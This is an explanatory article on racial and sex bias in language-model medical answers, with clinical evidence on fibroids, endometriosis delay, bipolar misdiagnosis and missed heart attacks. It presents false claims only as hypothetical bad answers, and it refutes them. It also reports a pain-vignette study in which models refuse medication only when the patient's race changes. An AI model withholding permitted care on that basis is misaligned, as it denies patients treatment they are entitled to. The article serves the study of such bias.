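# Race and sex bias in medical answers from language models: assumptions, delayed diagnosis and misdiagnosis

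## What counts as a health-equity failure in a medical answer

A health-equity failure is an answer that is worse for one group of patients because it relies on an unfounded assumption about the group or omits a group difference that matters for care. These are opposite mistakes, and fixing one can make the other worse. Medicine has long treated people differently by race and sex, sometimes for sound clinical reasons and often for none. Developers train language models on human writing that includes this history, and patients and doctors now ask the models about symptoms, test results and treatments.

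### One question, three answers

Take a 34-year-old woman who writes that she is Black, that her periods have become very heavy over the past year and that she has pain low in her pelvis most weeks. She asks what it could be.

A good answer gives her several possible causes. It puts fibroids, non-cancerous growths in the wall of the uterus, near the top and says plainly that Black women get them more often and at younger ages than white women. It also keeps endometriosis, in which tissue resembling the lining of the uterus grows outside it, on the list, along with infection and pregnancy complications. It suggests a pregnancy test, a blood count to look for anaemia and a pelvic ultrasound, and warns that a normal scan does not rule out endometriosis. It tells her to get care the same day if she faints or soaks through a pad every hour for several hours.

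Now suppose the answer tells her that pelvic pain in Black women usually comes from a sexually transmitted infection, and that endometriosis mainly affects white women. If she or a doctor believes this, she may take antibiotics she doesn't need while the real cause goes untreated.

The opposite bad answer is inoffensive but would be the same for a woman of any race. It says that heavy, painful periods are common, recommends ibuprofen and suggests keeping a diary for six months. It doesn't mention the patient's higher risk of fibroids or give her a reason to ask for a scan soon.

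A true fact can also mislead a patient. An answer that jumps from "fibroids are more common in Black women" to "you have fibroids" rules out endometriosis, just as an answer based on a false claim can. The fact should move fibroids up the list of possible diagnoses, but the other diagnoses should stay on it.

### How many people ask

Questions like hers are common. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In that survey, 34 percent said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and 25 percent use them to work out what is causing symptoms. Fifteen percent use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. False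 reassurance at that point could do the most to prolong a diagnostic delay, the time from first symptoms to a correct diagnosis.

Use is at least as common among Black adults (35 percent) and Hispanic adults (39 percent) as among white adults (29 percent). The figure for Asian adults is 56 percent, but it covers only English speakers.

The health-policy research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29 percent of people used AI for health information at least once a month in May 2026, up from 17 percent in June 2024. In a KFF poll from March 2026, 19 percent of people who used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18 percent said not having a regular provider was. These users may have nobody to correct a bad answer.

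Figures for clinicians need more care because many of them count every sort of AI. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that 81 percent of the nearly 1,700 US physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association (AMA) use AI in their work. The share in 2023 was 38 percent, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. The 81 percent includes use for billing codes and visit notes. Thirty-nine percent use AI to summarize research and standards of care, and 17 percent use it to help with diagnosis.

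The leading specialised product is OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. About 65 percent of US doctors used it in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters, according to a company figure reported by NBC News and cited in Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. Physicians ask such tools millions of clinical questions a week in total, according to *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

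### How a patient's race or sex reaches the model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next small piece of text across an enormous body of writing. They then adjust it, often using human ratings, to make its replies useful. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece given all the text so far, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete.

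The model processes the patient's race and her symptoms by the same procedure. The word "Black" is part of the same text as "heavy bleeding", and either can shift the probabilities of every word that follows. Whether the shift is sound depends on what the model learned from its training text to associate with the word.

A cue is any detail in a case that conveys the patient's identity. The most direct cue is a stated label, as in "a 34-year-old Black woman". Names are weaker and less specific, since a first name can also suggest age or social class. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, describe a study outside medicine in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude lists of names associated with different racial and ethnic groups and compared the advice for students. Pronouns signal gender. A clinical note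 can contain all of these cues. It often opens with age, race and sex in abbreviated form, then covers insurance, home circumstances and an earlier clinician's opinion of the patient.

A model may have access to a patient's race and sex even if the patient doesn't type them. Since July 2026, US users of ChatGPT have been able to connect their medical records, and with permission the model can use past visits, medications and laboratory results in ordinary conversation. These records commonly list race and sex, so both could affect an answer about something else.

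### Race, sex and the numbers behind a diagnosis

Race is a social category that people assign to themselves and others by ancestry, appearance and local custom, and the categories differ between countries. It can still greatly affect health because it influences where people live, what they earn, how much discrimination they face and how doctors treat them. Some gene variants are more common among people whose ancestors came from particular regions. The sickle cell variant, for example, is more common among people of different races whose ancestors lived where malaria was widespread. Race-based medicine treats race itself as a biological cause in diagnosis, dosing or test interpretation without good evidence. The best-known example is the multiplier that laboratories long applied to Black patients' kidney results.

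Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models*, make the usual distinction between sex differences, which come from chromosomes, hormones and anatomy, and gender effects, which come from social roles, behaviour and identity. Both can produce a gap in care. Endometriosis involves a sex difference because it needs tissue that few men have. Heart disease is under-diagnosed in women in good part because doctors and patients think of it as a man's disease, which is a gender effect more than a biological one. Gruber and colleagues add that researchers for decades excluded pregnant women and women of child-bearing age from clinical studies, so the literature that models learn from contains less about women.

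Prevalence is the share of a group that has a disease at a given time, and incidence is the rate at which new cases appear over a period, such as a year. Medical databases usually contain recorded prevalence, the share of a group with a diagnosis on file, which depends on how often doctors find the disease as well as on how many people have it.

The difference between true and recorded prevalence can mislead a model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 percent of Black women and 10 percent of white women have a disease, but doctors find 60 percent of the cases in white women and only 30 percent of those in Black women. Recorded prevalence is then 6 percent for white women and 3 percent for Black women. Suppose also that a set of symptoms is five times as common in women with the disease as in women without it, so that having the symptoms multiplies a woman's odds of disease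 by five. Starting from the true prevalence, a woman of either race with these symptoms has a 36 percent chance of disease. Starting from the recorded prevalence, the estimate is 24 percent for a white woman and 13 percent for a Black woman. Both estimates are too low, and the lower one gives a model less reason to suggest further tests for Black women, in whom doctors already miss the disease more often.

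Most tests of clinicians and models use a vignette, a short written patient case. Its advantage is that a researcher can change one word and keep the rest the same.

### Four kinds of failure

A medical answer makes a *false biological claim* when it states or relies on a bodily difference between groups that the evidence does not support. A standard example is the belief that Black people have thicker skin or feel less pain. The claim may be unstated and show up only as a lower dose or a different reading of a test.

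A *skewed judgement of how likely a disease is* overestimates or underestimates the disease's probability for a group. A model can underestimate the likelihood of endometriosis in a Black woman, or associate a disease so strongly with one race that it misses the disease in other patients. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, had five models generate patient cases and compared the patients' races with US disease statistics. All five models' distributions differed from the real ones. Generating a case is a different task from diagnosing a patient, so the result is evidence of a skewed association but only weak evidence of how the models would answer a real patient.

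*Different urgency or treatment for the same case* means that two patients with identical symptoms get different advice without a clinical reason. This is easiest to identify in pain treatment. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) includes pain vignettes in which every patient should receive medication, so a refusal that appears only when the patient's race changes is this kind of error, unless random variation between runs explains it. In emergency care, the corresponding error is under-triage, rating a case as less urgent than it is.

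An *equity omission* is the failure to mention a documented disparity, an access barrier or a group-specific risk that should change the advice. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026), a set of 47 women's health questions, treats this as a separate type of failure and gives ignoring racial disparities in fibroids as the example. Four of the questions test for it, and they cover fibroids, delay in diagnosing endometriosis, misdiagnosis of bipolar disorder and repeated use of emergency contraception. *WHBench* also scores avoiding biased language separately from taking a patient's social circumstances into account, and all 22 models did far better at avoiding biased language.

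One answer can fail in several of these ways at once. For example, a false belief about pain tolerance may lead to a recommendation for weaker treatment. A researcher who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether it came from that belief, a skewed estimate of how likely a diagnosis is, or something else.

### Why hiding race and sex is only a partial cure

Hiding the patient's identity from the model should reduce these failures, but it is seldom fully possible. Deleting "Black" from the woman's message would remove the trigger for the false claim about infection. It should also reduce unequal treatment of identical cases, because prompts that differ only in race become the same prompt once every trace of race is gone. In real messages, however, a name, a neighbourhood or a line from an old note can still reveal race, and sex can't be removed from a question about periods.

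Deleting the patient's race leads to other failures. Without it, the best available estimate of her fibroid risk is the average for all women, which is too low for her. Deletion therefore replaces the skew caused by a stereotype with a smaller one caused by the loss of real information. It also guarantees the equity omission, because the answer cannot mention a risk specific to a group that the model has no sign she belongs to. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* similarly warns that forcing equal outputs across races can suppress relevant clinical features.

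Researchers need separate tests for whether a model misuses a group difference and whether it ignores one, but much of the research on bias has looked only for misuse. Omar and colleagues define demographic bias as systematic variation in a model's output by characteristics such as gender, race or age. Under that definition, the good answer about fibroids is suspect because a white woman would get a different one, while the bland advice about ibuprofen raises no concern.

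The problem extends beyond medicine. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assume groups should always be treated the same. They offer an alternative set of 16,000 questions, of which half require distinguishing between two groups and the other half require treating them the same. The questions are divided into eight sets, whose subjects include law, religion and occupations but not medicine.

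A model gets two scores, one for difference awareness and one for contextual awareness. On questions where a difference between groups matters, let A be the number of times the model picks the right group, B the number of times it picks the wrong group, and C the number of times it answers that there is no difference. Difference awareness is A / (A + B + C). On questions where the groups should be treated alike, let D and E be the number of times it singles out one group or the other. Contextual awareness is A / (A + D + E). If the test has equal numbers of both kinds of question, a model that always reports a difference, and names the right group whenever one exists, scores 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on contextual awareness. A model that never reports a difference scores 0 on difference awareness.

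Researchers disagree about why models do badly on such questions. The common explanation is that models cannot recognise differences that matter, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that they often can, and default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. As evidence, they use a two-step prompt that has the model decide whether a difference is relevant before it answers. They tested ten models on four question sets, and this prompt gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

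That result is only partly encouraging for medicine, because Zhang and colleagues tested only questions about values. They excluded factual questions because a wrong answer may mean only that the model lacks the fact. Equity omissions in medicine often depend on facts. If a model has learned about the disparity in fibroids, a better prompt may bring it out, but no ordering of steps will supply the correct facts about a disparity that its training text got wrong.

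### Kinds of evidence

Clinical studies of patients show which group differences are real, so they are needed to judge whether an answer has misused or omitted one. Researchers test models by probing what they associate with each group, running paired-patient experiments that change only race or sex, as in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), and scoring written answers against lists of criteria. Other researchers study products already in use, with the patients and clinicians who rely on them.

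## What clinical studies show about fibroids, endometriosis and bipolar disorder

An answer about pelvic pain or low mood must reflect real group differences, but the strength of the evidence for them varies by condition. Studies have repeatedly found more fibroids in Black women than in white women. Doctors diagnose endometriosis less often in Black women, but no one has shown that Black women get it less often. Sex differences in bipolar disorder are modest, and psychiatrists disagree about which diagnostic mistake is more common.

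### How much more common fibroids are in Black women

Around 2000, textbooks stated that 20 to 25 percent of women of reproductive age had fibroids and that Black women had them three to nine times as often as white women, according to the NIH Office of Research on Women's Health (2003). Most such estimates were based on women who had seen a doctor about symptoms or had surgery. Because many fibroids cause no symptoms, the estimates could not show how much of the gap came from differences in diagnosis rather than in how often women had fibroids.

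Baird, Dunson and colleagues (2003), in *High cumulative incidence of uterine leiomyoma in black and white women*, scanned women for fibroids (leiomyomas) whether or not they had symptoms. They studied 1,364 randomly chosen members of an urban health plan, aged 35 to 49, who had joined the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences' *Uterine Fibroid Study* between 1996 and 1999. Those who still menstruated had an ultrasound. For the others, most of whom had had a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus), the researchers relied on medical records and the women's own reports. Of the premenopausal women, 35 percent already had a fibroid diagnosis, and ultrasound found fibroids in 51 percent of the rest.

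The researchers then estimated cumulative incidence, the share of women who have developed a condition by a given age. By age 50, it was over 80 percent for Black women and nearly 70 percent for white women. The gap is wider earlier in life. The review *Uterine fibroid management* reports a cumulative incidence by age 35 of 60 percent for Black women and 40 percent for white women. Most women of either race eventually get fibroids, and a large part of the racial difference is in the age at which they develop them.

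*Uterine fibroid incidence and growth in an ultrasound-based, prospective study* (Baird, Patchel and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,693 Black women aged 23 to 35 who had no fibroid diagnosis, scanning them at the start and again about 18 months later. Of the 1,123 who started without fibroids and returned, 9.4 percent had developed at least one. The rate was 6 percent among women aged 23 to 25 and 13 percent among those aged 32 to 35. The study confirms that fibroids start early in Black women, but it cannot show how much earlier than in white women because it had no white comparison group.

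Studies that count diagnoses show a much larger ratio than the 2003 scans did. *Uterine Fibroid Diagnosis by Race and Ethnicity* (Mitro, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) covered 1.9 million patients of a Northern California health system between 2009 and 2022. After adjustment for age, Black patients received new fibroid diagnoses at 3.11 times the rate of white patients. *Variation in the incidence of uterine leiomyoma among premenopausal women* (1997) covered 95,061 nurses and reported a ratio of 3.25 after adjustment for weight, childbearing, contraceptive use and other factors. The ratio was similar among nurses who had recently had a check-up, so unequal access to a doctor probably doesn't explain it.

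Scans of younger women also show a ratio above three. For *Presence of Fibroids on Transvaginal Ultrasonography in a Community-Based, Diverse Cohort*, Huang, Magaoay and colleagues (2023) scanned 996 women aged 25 to 45 who were not seeking treatment. *Racial Disparities in Uterine Fibroids and Endometriosis* (Katon, Plowden and Marsh, 2023) cites one study that scanned even younger women without symptoms and another that counted diagnoses in medical records.

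| What researchers counted | Black women | White women | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibroids on ultrasound, ages 18–30, no symptoms | 26% | 7% | 3.7 | Katon and colleagues |
| Fibroids on ultrasound, ages 25–45 | 35.7% | 10.7% | 3.3 | Huang and colleagues |
| Any fibroids by age 50, estimated mainly from ultrasound | over 80% | nearly 70% | about 1.2 | Baird, Dunson and colleagues |
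| Diagnosis on record, ages 18–65 | 18.5% | 10.3% | 1.8 | Katon and colleagues |
| New diagnoses per 1,000 nurses a year, ages 25–44 | 30.6 | 8.9 | 3.4 | *Variation in the incidence of uterine leiomyoma among premenopausal women* |

Part of the spread arises because some ratios compare the shares of women who have fibroids, while others compare rates of new diagnoses. Once 70 percent of white women have fibroids, the share of Black women who have them can be at most 1.4 times as high, because a share cannot exceed 100 percent. Rates of new diagnoses don't have this limit.

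The ceiling is only part of the explanation. If Black women developed fibroids at three times the white rate at every age, and 70 percent of white women had them by 50, then about 97 percent of Black women would have them by that age. The share without fibroids would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 percent. The 2003 estimate for Black women was only a little over 80 percent, so the threefold ratio cannot hold for the disease itself at every age.

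Age probably accounts for some of the remainder. A study of women in their twenties and thirties includes many Black women's fibroids but misses those that white women will develop later. Detection probably accounts for more. Doctors usually look for fibroids only when there is a reason, such as heavy bleeding, pain or a mass large enough to feel, whereas screening also finds fibroids without symptoms. The review *Uterine fibroids* cites a prevalence of about 33 percent from clinical diagnosis, 50 percent from ultrasound and 77 percent from examining tissue. If white women's fibroids are more often small and symptomless, counting diagnoses will exaggerate the racial gap in prevalence, though it may better indicate who needs care. For a 34-year-old with heavy bleeding, a ratio near three is more relevant than the 1.2 for women who have reached 50.

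Some of the scan results are hard to reconcile. Huang and colleagues found fibroids in 10.7 percent of white women up to age 45, far below the 40 percent by age 35 reported in *Uterine fibroid management*. They excluded women who had had uterine surgery or recently taken hormones, which would remove some of the worst cases but seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The figures for other groups are newer and less settled. Mitro and colleagues found that, compared with white patients, fibroid diagnosis rates were 71 percent higher in South Asian patients, 47 percent higher in East Asian, 37 percent higher in Hispanic and 29 percent higher in Southeast Asian patients. Huang and colleagues found fibroids in 21.8 percent of Chinese American women, but Hispanic women had them about as often as white women. An older study in *Uterine fibroids* found slightly lower rates in East and South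 Asian women than in white women. An answer that names only Black women as at higher risk may therefore be incomplete.

### Severity, surgery and proposed causes

Black women tend to have larger fibroids, more of them, and more severe symptoms. In the sample Huang and colleagues scanned, the largest fibroid averaged 3.9 centimetres in Black women and 3.2 in white women, although this difference was not statistically significant.

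Black women also have more surgery. French reports in *Uterine Fibroids Are Common in Middle-Aged Women* that 12 percent of Black women and 5 percent of white women in the 2003 sample had had a hysterectomy with a diagnosis of fibroids. Among women already diagnosed, however, hysterectomy is more common in white women. *Uterine fibroids with heavy menstrual bleeding stratified by race*, which used US insurance claims, found that 37.8 percent of Black women and 43.9 percent of white women with commercial insurance went on to have a hysterectomy. Among women on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, the figures were 32.0 and 46.8 percent. Black women in both groups more often had a myomectomy, which removes the fibroids and keeps the uterus. The higher hysterectomy rate among Black women overall therefore seems to come from having more disease and developing it earlier.

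Claims data cannot show how many of these women got the operation they wanted. Katon and colleagues report that Black women are more interested in keeping their uterus, and suggest that the reasons include cultural values, later childbearing and mistrust of a medical system with a history of forced sterilisation. When Black women do have a hysterectomy, they have about twice the odds of an open abdominal operation instead of a minimally invasive one, which has a shorter recovery and fewer complications. Larger fibroids and poorer access to specialist surgeons may explain part of this disparity. It persists in the Veterans Health Administration, where access is better, so access cannot fully explain it.

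The cause of the racial difference in fibroids is unknown. Katon and colleagues attribute it largely to unequal exposures over a lifetime and cite studies of several possible causes. Women with the most chronic stress had 24 percent higher odds of fibroids than those with the least. In a cohort of more than 22,000 Black women, US-born women who reported the most everyday racism had a 27 percent higher incidence than those who reported the least. Black women who had ever used hair relaxers had a 17 percent higher incidence than those who never had. Other possible causes include vitamin D deficiency, air pollution and an earlier first period.

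These associations are too small to explain a threefold gap in diagnoses between Black and white women. Even if every Black woman and no white woman had the highest levels of stress and racism and used relaxers, multiplying the three effects would give a ratio of only about 1.8. That ratio is an overestimate, because the exposures overlap and some of the associations may not be causal.

Genes may contribute to Black women's higher risk of fibroids. Researchers have found differences in gene activity between fibroids from Black and white women, but Katon and colleagues point out that stress and other exposures can also alter gene activity. Huang and colleagues think it plausible that women inherit a predisposition and that later exposures affect how the fibroids progress. The evidence is strong enough for a language model to say that Black women have a higher risk, but not that the cause is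 genetic.

Doctors also once suspected that pelvic infection could cause fibroids. Several studies have since looked for a link with chlamydia, genital herpes and bacterial vaginosis but found none.

### How long endometriosis takes to diagnose

The newest large estimate of diagnostic delay in endometriosis comes from France. Margueritte and colleagues used national health records to study 9,088 women who received a first hospital diagnosis between the ages of 18 and 25. Gallagher (2026) reports in *Endometriosis Diagnostic Delay Nears 9 Years in Young Women* that the median delay was 8.9 years, starting at a median age of 14.9. The researchers counted the delay from the first time a woman had two of three events within six months: a consultation, a prescription for pain or hormonal medicine, or a pelvic scan. They looked back only ten years, so they could not measure longer delays, and they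 could not see how long women were in pain before seeking care.

Figures from other countries come mostly from surveys. *Time to Diagnose Endometriosis* (De Corte, Klinghardt and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies published since 2018. Newer surveys include *A decade to wait* (Ellis and Wood, 2024), from New Zealand; *Diagnostic Delays and Economic Burden in Japanese Women with Endometriosis* (Nishimata and Sato, 2025); and *Physician Communication, Repeated Healthcare Encounters, and Diagnostic Delay in Endometriosis*, from Romania.

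| Country | Delay from first symptoms | Women surveyed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | mean 11.4 years | 689 | De Corte and colleagues |
| New Zealand | mean 9.7 years | 1,024 | Ellis and Wood |
| Romania | mean 9.1 years | 150 | *Physician Communication, Repeated Healthcare Encounters, and Diagnostic Delay in Endometriosis* |
| United States | mean 8.6 years | 601 | De Corte and colleagues |
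| United Kingdom | median 8 years | 101 | De Corte and colleagues |
| Australia | mean 6.4 years | 601 | De Corte and colleagues |
| Canada | mean 5.4 years | 1,686 | De Corte and colleagues |
| Japan | median 1.5 years | 220 | Nishimata and Sato |

The table is a poor basis for ranking countries because a study's method can affect the reported delay more than the country does. Online surveys attract women with strong reasons to answer and rely on their memories of when pain began. A few very long waits can also raise the mean above the median. In the Japanese survey, the median delay was 1.5 years, but the average ages at first symptoms and at diagnosis were 3.4 years apart. A US study of insurance claims reported a mean delay of only 2.1 years, but it counted from the first claim for a symptom and excluded delays longer than five years.

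Part of the delay in diagnosis comes before a woman sees a doctor, and De Corte and colleagues put this part at one to four years. Some women don't recognise the symptoms, and many have learned to see severe period pain as normal. Cost, poor access to care and fear of a diagnosis also keep women away.

A woman then waits for a doctor to suspect endometriosis and refer her. In the French records, 91 percent of the women first saw a general practitioner. At that visit, 67 percent got a prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller and 8.5 percent had a pelvic ultrasound. The median time to a first ultrasound was 3.1 years. Doctors, too, can treat severe pain as normal. In a British survey of 101 women, those who felt their general practitioner had not taken their pain seriously had waited a median of 12 years from first symptoms, against 6 for the others. A long wait could also make a woman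 remember her doctor as dismissive, so the comparison doesn't prove that dismissal doubled the delay. *An Aotearoa New Zealand survey of the impact and diagnostic delay* found that women had seen an average of 4.8 doctors before diagnosis.

De Corte and colleagues conclude that doctors account for more of the delay than patients do. That fits the New Zealand survey, in which women took an average of 2.9 years to see a doctor and then waited another 5.8 for a diagnosis. But in Canada, women took longer to see a doctor (3.1 years on average) than they then waited for a diagnosis (2.3 years).

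Endometriosis was slow to confirm because doctors long treated a tissue sample as the only firm proof, and getting one usually meant laparoscopy, an operation in which a surgeon looks inside the abdomen with a camera. A woman without access to a surgeon, insurance or time off work could go without a diagnosis indefinitely. In 2026 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists changed its guidance so that doctors can diagnose endometriosis from symptoms, an examination or both, and start treatment without laparoscopy, as Baylor College of Medicine explains. A language model's answer is therefore out of date if it says surgery is required before treatment. The guideline recommends transvaginal ultrasound as the first scan.

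Few studies of delay report ethnicity, and the French one did not. *Association Between Age, Race, Ethnicity, and Body Mass Index* (Imbroane, Fazeli and colleagues, 2025) is the largest US comparison, using records from 67 health care organisations. It measured the time from a recorded diagnosis of pelvic pain to one of endometriosis in matched groups. The median was 1.34 years for Black patients and 0.67 for white patients, with 12,242 in each group. It was 1.11 years for Hispanic patients and 0.68 for non-Hispanic patients. Asian and white patients did not differ significantly.

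Income could still explain some of the gap. The researchers matched patients on billing codes for problems such as unemployment and poor housing, but only 8.2 percent of patients had any such code. On the other hand, every patient in the study eventually got a diagnosis, so the study understates the disparity if doctors never diagnose some Black women.

### The belief that endometriosis is rare in Black women

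Doctors' expectations may explain part of the longer wait. Early theories attributed endometriosis to contraception and late childbearing, so it came to be seen as a disease of prosperous white women. Farland and Horne (2019), in *Disparity in endometriosis diagnoses between racial/ethnic groups*, trace this idea through the medical literature. A 1953 paper by Meigs associated the disease with private patients who had put off marriage and children. Other doctors inferred that it was uncommon in Black women, who were less often private patients. As late as 1979, Buttram described typical endometriosis patients as "usually well-dressed" with "trim figures".

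Chatman had already challenged the belief in 1976. Among Black women who had a laparoscopy to investigate pelvic pain, about 20 percent had endometriosis. Roughly 38 percent of those had earlier been misdiagnosed with pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs often caused by sexually transmitted bacteria.

A belief like this can produce its own evidence. A doctor who expects infection prescribes antibiotics and doesn't order a laparoscopy. For most of the last century, endometriosis wasn't diagnosed without one, so the records showed little of it in Black women and seemed to confirm the belief. Language models learn from both the old textbooks and the records.

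Modern studies still find that Black women are diagnosed with endometriosis less often than white women. Bougie and colleagues pooled 16 studies in 2019 and found that Black women had about half the odds of a diagnosis (odds ratio 0.49, 95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.83). Asian women had higher odds than white women (odds ratio 1.63). The estimate for Hispanic women, 0.46, was too imprecise to distinguish from no difference.

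Katon and colleagues also found lower recorded prevalence of endometriosis in Black women. In two studies of the general population the gap was small, with prevalence ranging from 0.7 to 4 percent in Black women and from 0.9 to 7 percent in white women. In a study of women having surgery it was much larger, with 12.5 percent of Black women and 67 percent of white women recorded as having the disease. But the surgical figures depend on why the women had surgery. If more of the Black women were having surgery for fibroids, a smaller share of them would have endometriosis even if the disease were equally common in Black and white women overall.

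The abstract of the same review nevertheless states that the data suggest no racial difference in incidence. Both findings could be true if doctors miss a larger share of cases in Black women. But the evidence for equal incidence is thin. It comes largely from research among private patients from the 1950s to the 1970s, and the review concludes that it is unclear whether a difference exists.

The best clue comes from women with infertility, who are more likely to have had a thorough gynaecological examination. When Bougie and colleagues looked only at these women, the gap for Black women shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Farland and Horne take this as a sign that disparities in diagnosis shrink once women reach care. The smaller gap could also reflect which women get to an infertility clinic.

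### Bipolar disorder

A person with bipolar disorder has episodes of depression and episodes of mania, in which mood and energy rise so far that judgement fails. Bipolar I involves at least one full manic episode. Bipolar II involves depression and hypomania, a milder high that may just feel like a productive week.

Men and women get bipolar disorder at nearly the same rate overall. *Is sex important? Gender differences in bipolar disorder* (Diflorio and Jones, 2010) reviews how its course differs between them. Most studies found that women more often have bipolar II, rapid cycling (four or more episodes in a year) and mixed episodes, in which manic and depressive symptoms occur together. The studies did not consistently show differences in the number of depressive episodes, age at onset, severity or response to treatment. The common claim that women's bipolar disorder is more depressive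 therefore has weak support.

Childbirth makes the clearest difference in bipolar disorder. *Risk of postpartum relapse in bipolar disorder and postpartum psychosis* (Wesseloo et al., 2016) pooled studies and found that 37 percent of women with bipolar disorder relapsed after giving birth. Childbirth can also reveal the disorder. *Psychiatric disorders with postpartum onset* (Munk-Olsen et al., 2012) used Danish registers to follow women after their first contact with psychiatric services for a condition other than bipolar disorder. Within 15 years, about 14 percent of those whose first contact came in the month after giving birth had a bipolar diagnosis, compared with 4 percent of those whose first contact did not follow a recent birth. An answer about new depression in a woman who has just had a baby should therefore include a question about past mania or hypomania.

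Doctors often mistake bipolar disorder for ordinary depression because people seek help when they are low and seldom report hypomania as a symptom. This can be harmful because antidepressants taken alone can bring on mania in some patients. *Perceptions and impact of bipolar disorder* (Hirschfeld, Lewis and Vornik, 2003) reports a survey of 600 people with the disorder, 69 percent of whom said they were first misdiagnosed, most often with depression. More than a third had waited at least ten years for the right diagnosis. The respondents came from a patient organisation and answered from memory, so the true figures could be lower. Bipolar II is easier to miss and, in most studies, more common in women, so women may be more likely to be misdiagnosed this way, but direct evidence for that is limited.

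The evidence on borderline personality disorder, a lasting pattern of unstable moods, relationships and self-image, is more disputed. Its mood swings usually last hours, whereas bipolar episodes last days or weeks, but a doctor may miss the difference in a short appointment. One worry is that doctors misdiagnose women with bipolar disorder as borderline, but the best-known measurements are of the opposite error, mistaken bipolar diagnoses. For *Is bipolar disorder overdiagnosed?* (2008), Zimmerman and colleagues gave structured interviews to 700 psychiatric outpatients. The interview confirmed the diagnosis in fewer than half of the 145 who reported an earlier bipolar diagnosis. In a follow-up analysis from the same group, nearly 40 percent of patients with borderline personality disorder reported an earlier bipolar diagnosis that the interview did not support, compared with about 10 percent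 of other patients.

Missed diagnosis and overdiagnosis of bipolar disorder can be common at the same time. Hirschfeld and colleagues asked people with bipolar disorder what diagnoses doctors had given them before. Zimmerman and colleagues checked whether people who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder had it. Critics of Zimmerman's approach argue that strict interview criteria miss mild or brief hypomania. If so, some of the diagnoses counted as wrong were correct.

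Women make up about three quarters of patients diagnosed with borderline personality disorder in clinics, but a US survey of almost 35,000 adults found the disorder in 6.2 percent of women and 5.6 percent of men, a difference that was not statistically significant (Grant et al., 2008). Women may be overrepresented in clinics because they seek treatment more often, or because clinicians diagnose them more readily.

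Race also affects psychiatric diagnosis. Gara and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of patient race and ethnicity on clinical assessment in patients with affective disorders*, compared clinicians' diagnoses with those of experts who did not know the patients' race. Clinicians diagnosed schizophrenia and related disorders more often in Black patients than in white patients, even after the researchers adjusted for whether the experts had found a serious mood disorder.

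### Missed heart attacks in women

Missed diagnoses can be measured more reliably for heart attacks than for any of these conditions, because blood tests and heart tracings can show within hours or days who had one. *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department* (Pope et al., 2000) followed 10,689 patients who came to US emergency departments with chest pain or other symptoms of a possible heart problem. Doctors mistakenly sent home 2.1 percent of those who were having a heart attack. Among all patients with a heart attack or unstable angina, women under 55 had 6.7 times the odds of a mistaken discharge, and nonwhite patients had 2.2 times the odds. These ratios are imprecise because few patients were sent home by mistake.

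Women's heart attack symptoms differ only partly from men's, though that difference is the usual explanation for missed diagnoses. Lichtman and colleagues (2018) interviewed 2,009 women and 976 men aged 18 to 55 who had had a heart attack. Eighty-seven percent of the women and 89.5 percent of the men had felt chest pain, pressure or tightness. Women more often had three or more other symptoms, such as nausea or jaw pain. Among patients who had sought care for similar symptoms before going to hospital, 53 percent of women and 37 percent of men said the clinician had not thought the problem was their heart.

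## What models have absorbed about race and disease

The medical writing that language models learn from often mentions races and diseases together. Some of these pairings come from careful studies. Others come from exam questions with stereotyped patients, from case reports whose writers mentioned race only when it seemed to matter, and from formulas that medical societies have since withdrawn. Ordinary training text doesn't mark which pairings are well supported, and decades of papers that use a formula can outweigh a few years of papers that reject it. Developers can suppress false claims afterwards by training on human ratings, but only if the raters recognise the claims as false.

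### How missed diagnoses distort an estimate

A model can also learn something false from records that contain no errors. Take the earlier invented example, in which a disease is equally common in two groups of women but doctors detect 60 percent of the cases in one (group A here) and 30 percent in the other (group B). Suppose that the disease is endometriosis and that a model refers any woman whose estimated risk is at least 20 percent. The table follows one woman from each group, whose symptoms multiply her odds by five. (Odds are the chance that she has the disease divided by the chance that she doesn't.)

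| | True figures, either group | Records, group A | Records, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Odds before symptoms | 0.111 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| Odds after symptoms | 0.556 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Probability of disease | 36% | 24% | 13% |
| Referred if the threshold is 20% | yes | yes | no |

If the model relied on the records, only the woman from group B would miss her referral. With a threshold of 10 percent, the model would refer both women, and with a threshold of 30 percent it would refer neither, although both should be referred.

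The error can then compound. Suppose the referrals uncover half of the cases that doctors had missed in group A. Detection there rises to 80 percent and recorded prevalence to 8 percent, while recorded prevalence in group B stays at 3 percent. A later model trained on the new records would estimate 30 percent for the woman from group A and still 13 percent for the woman from group B.

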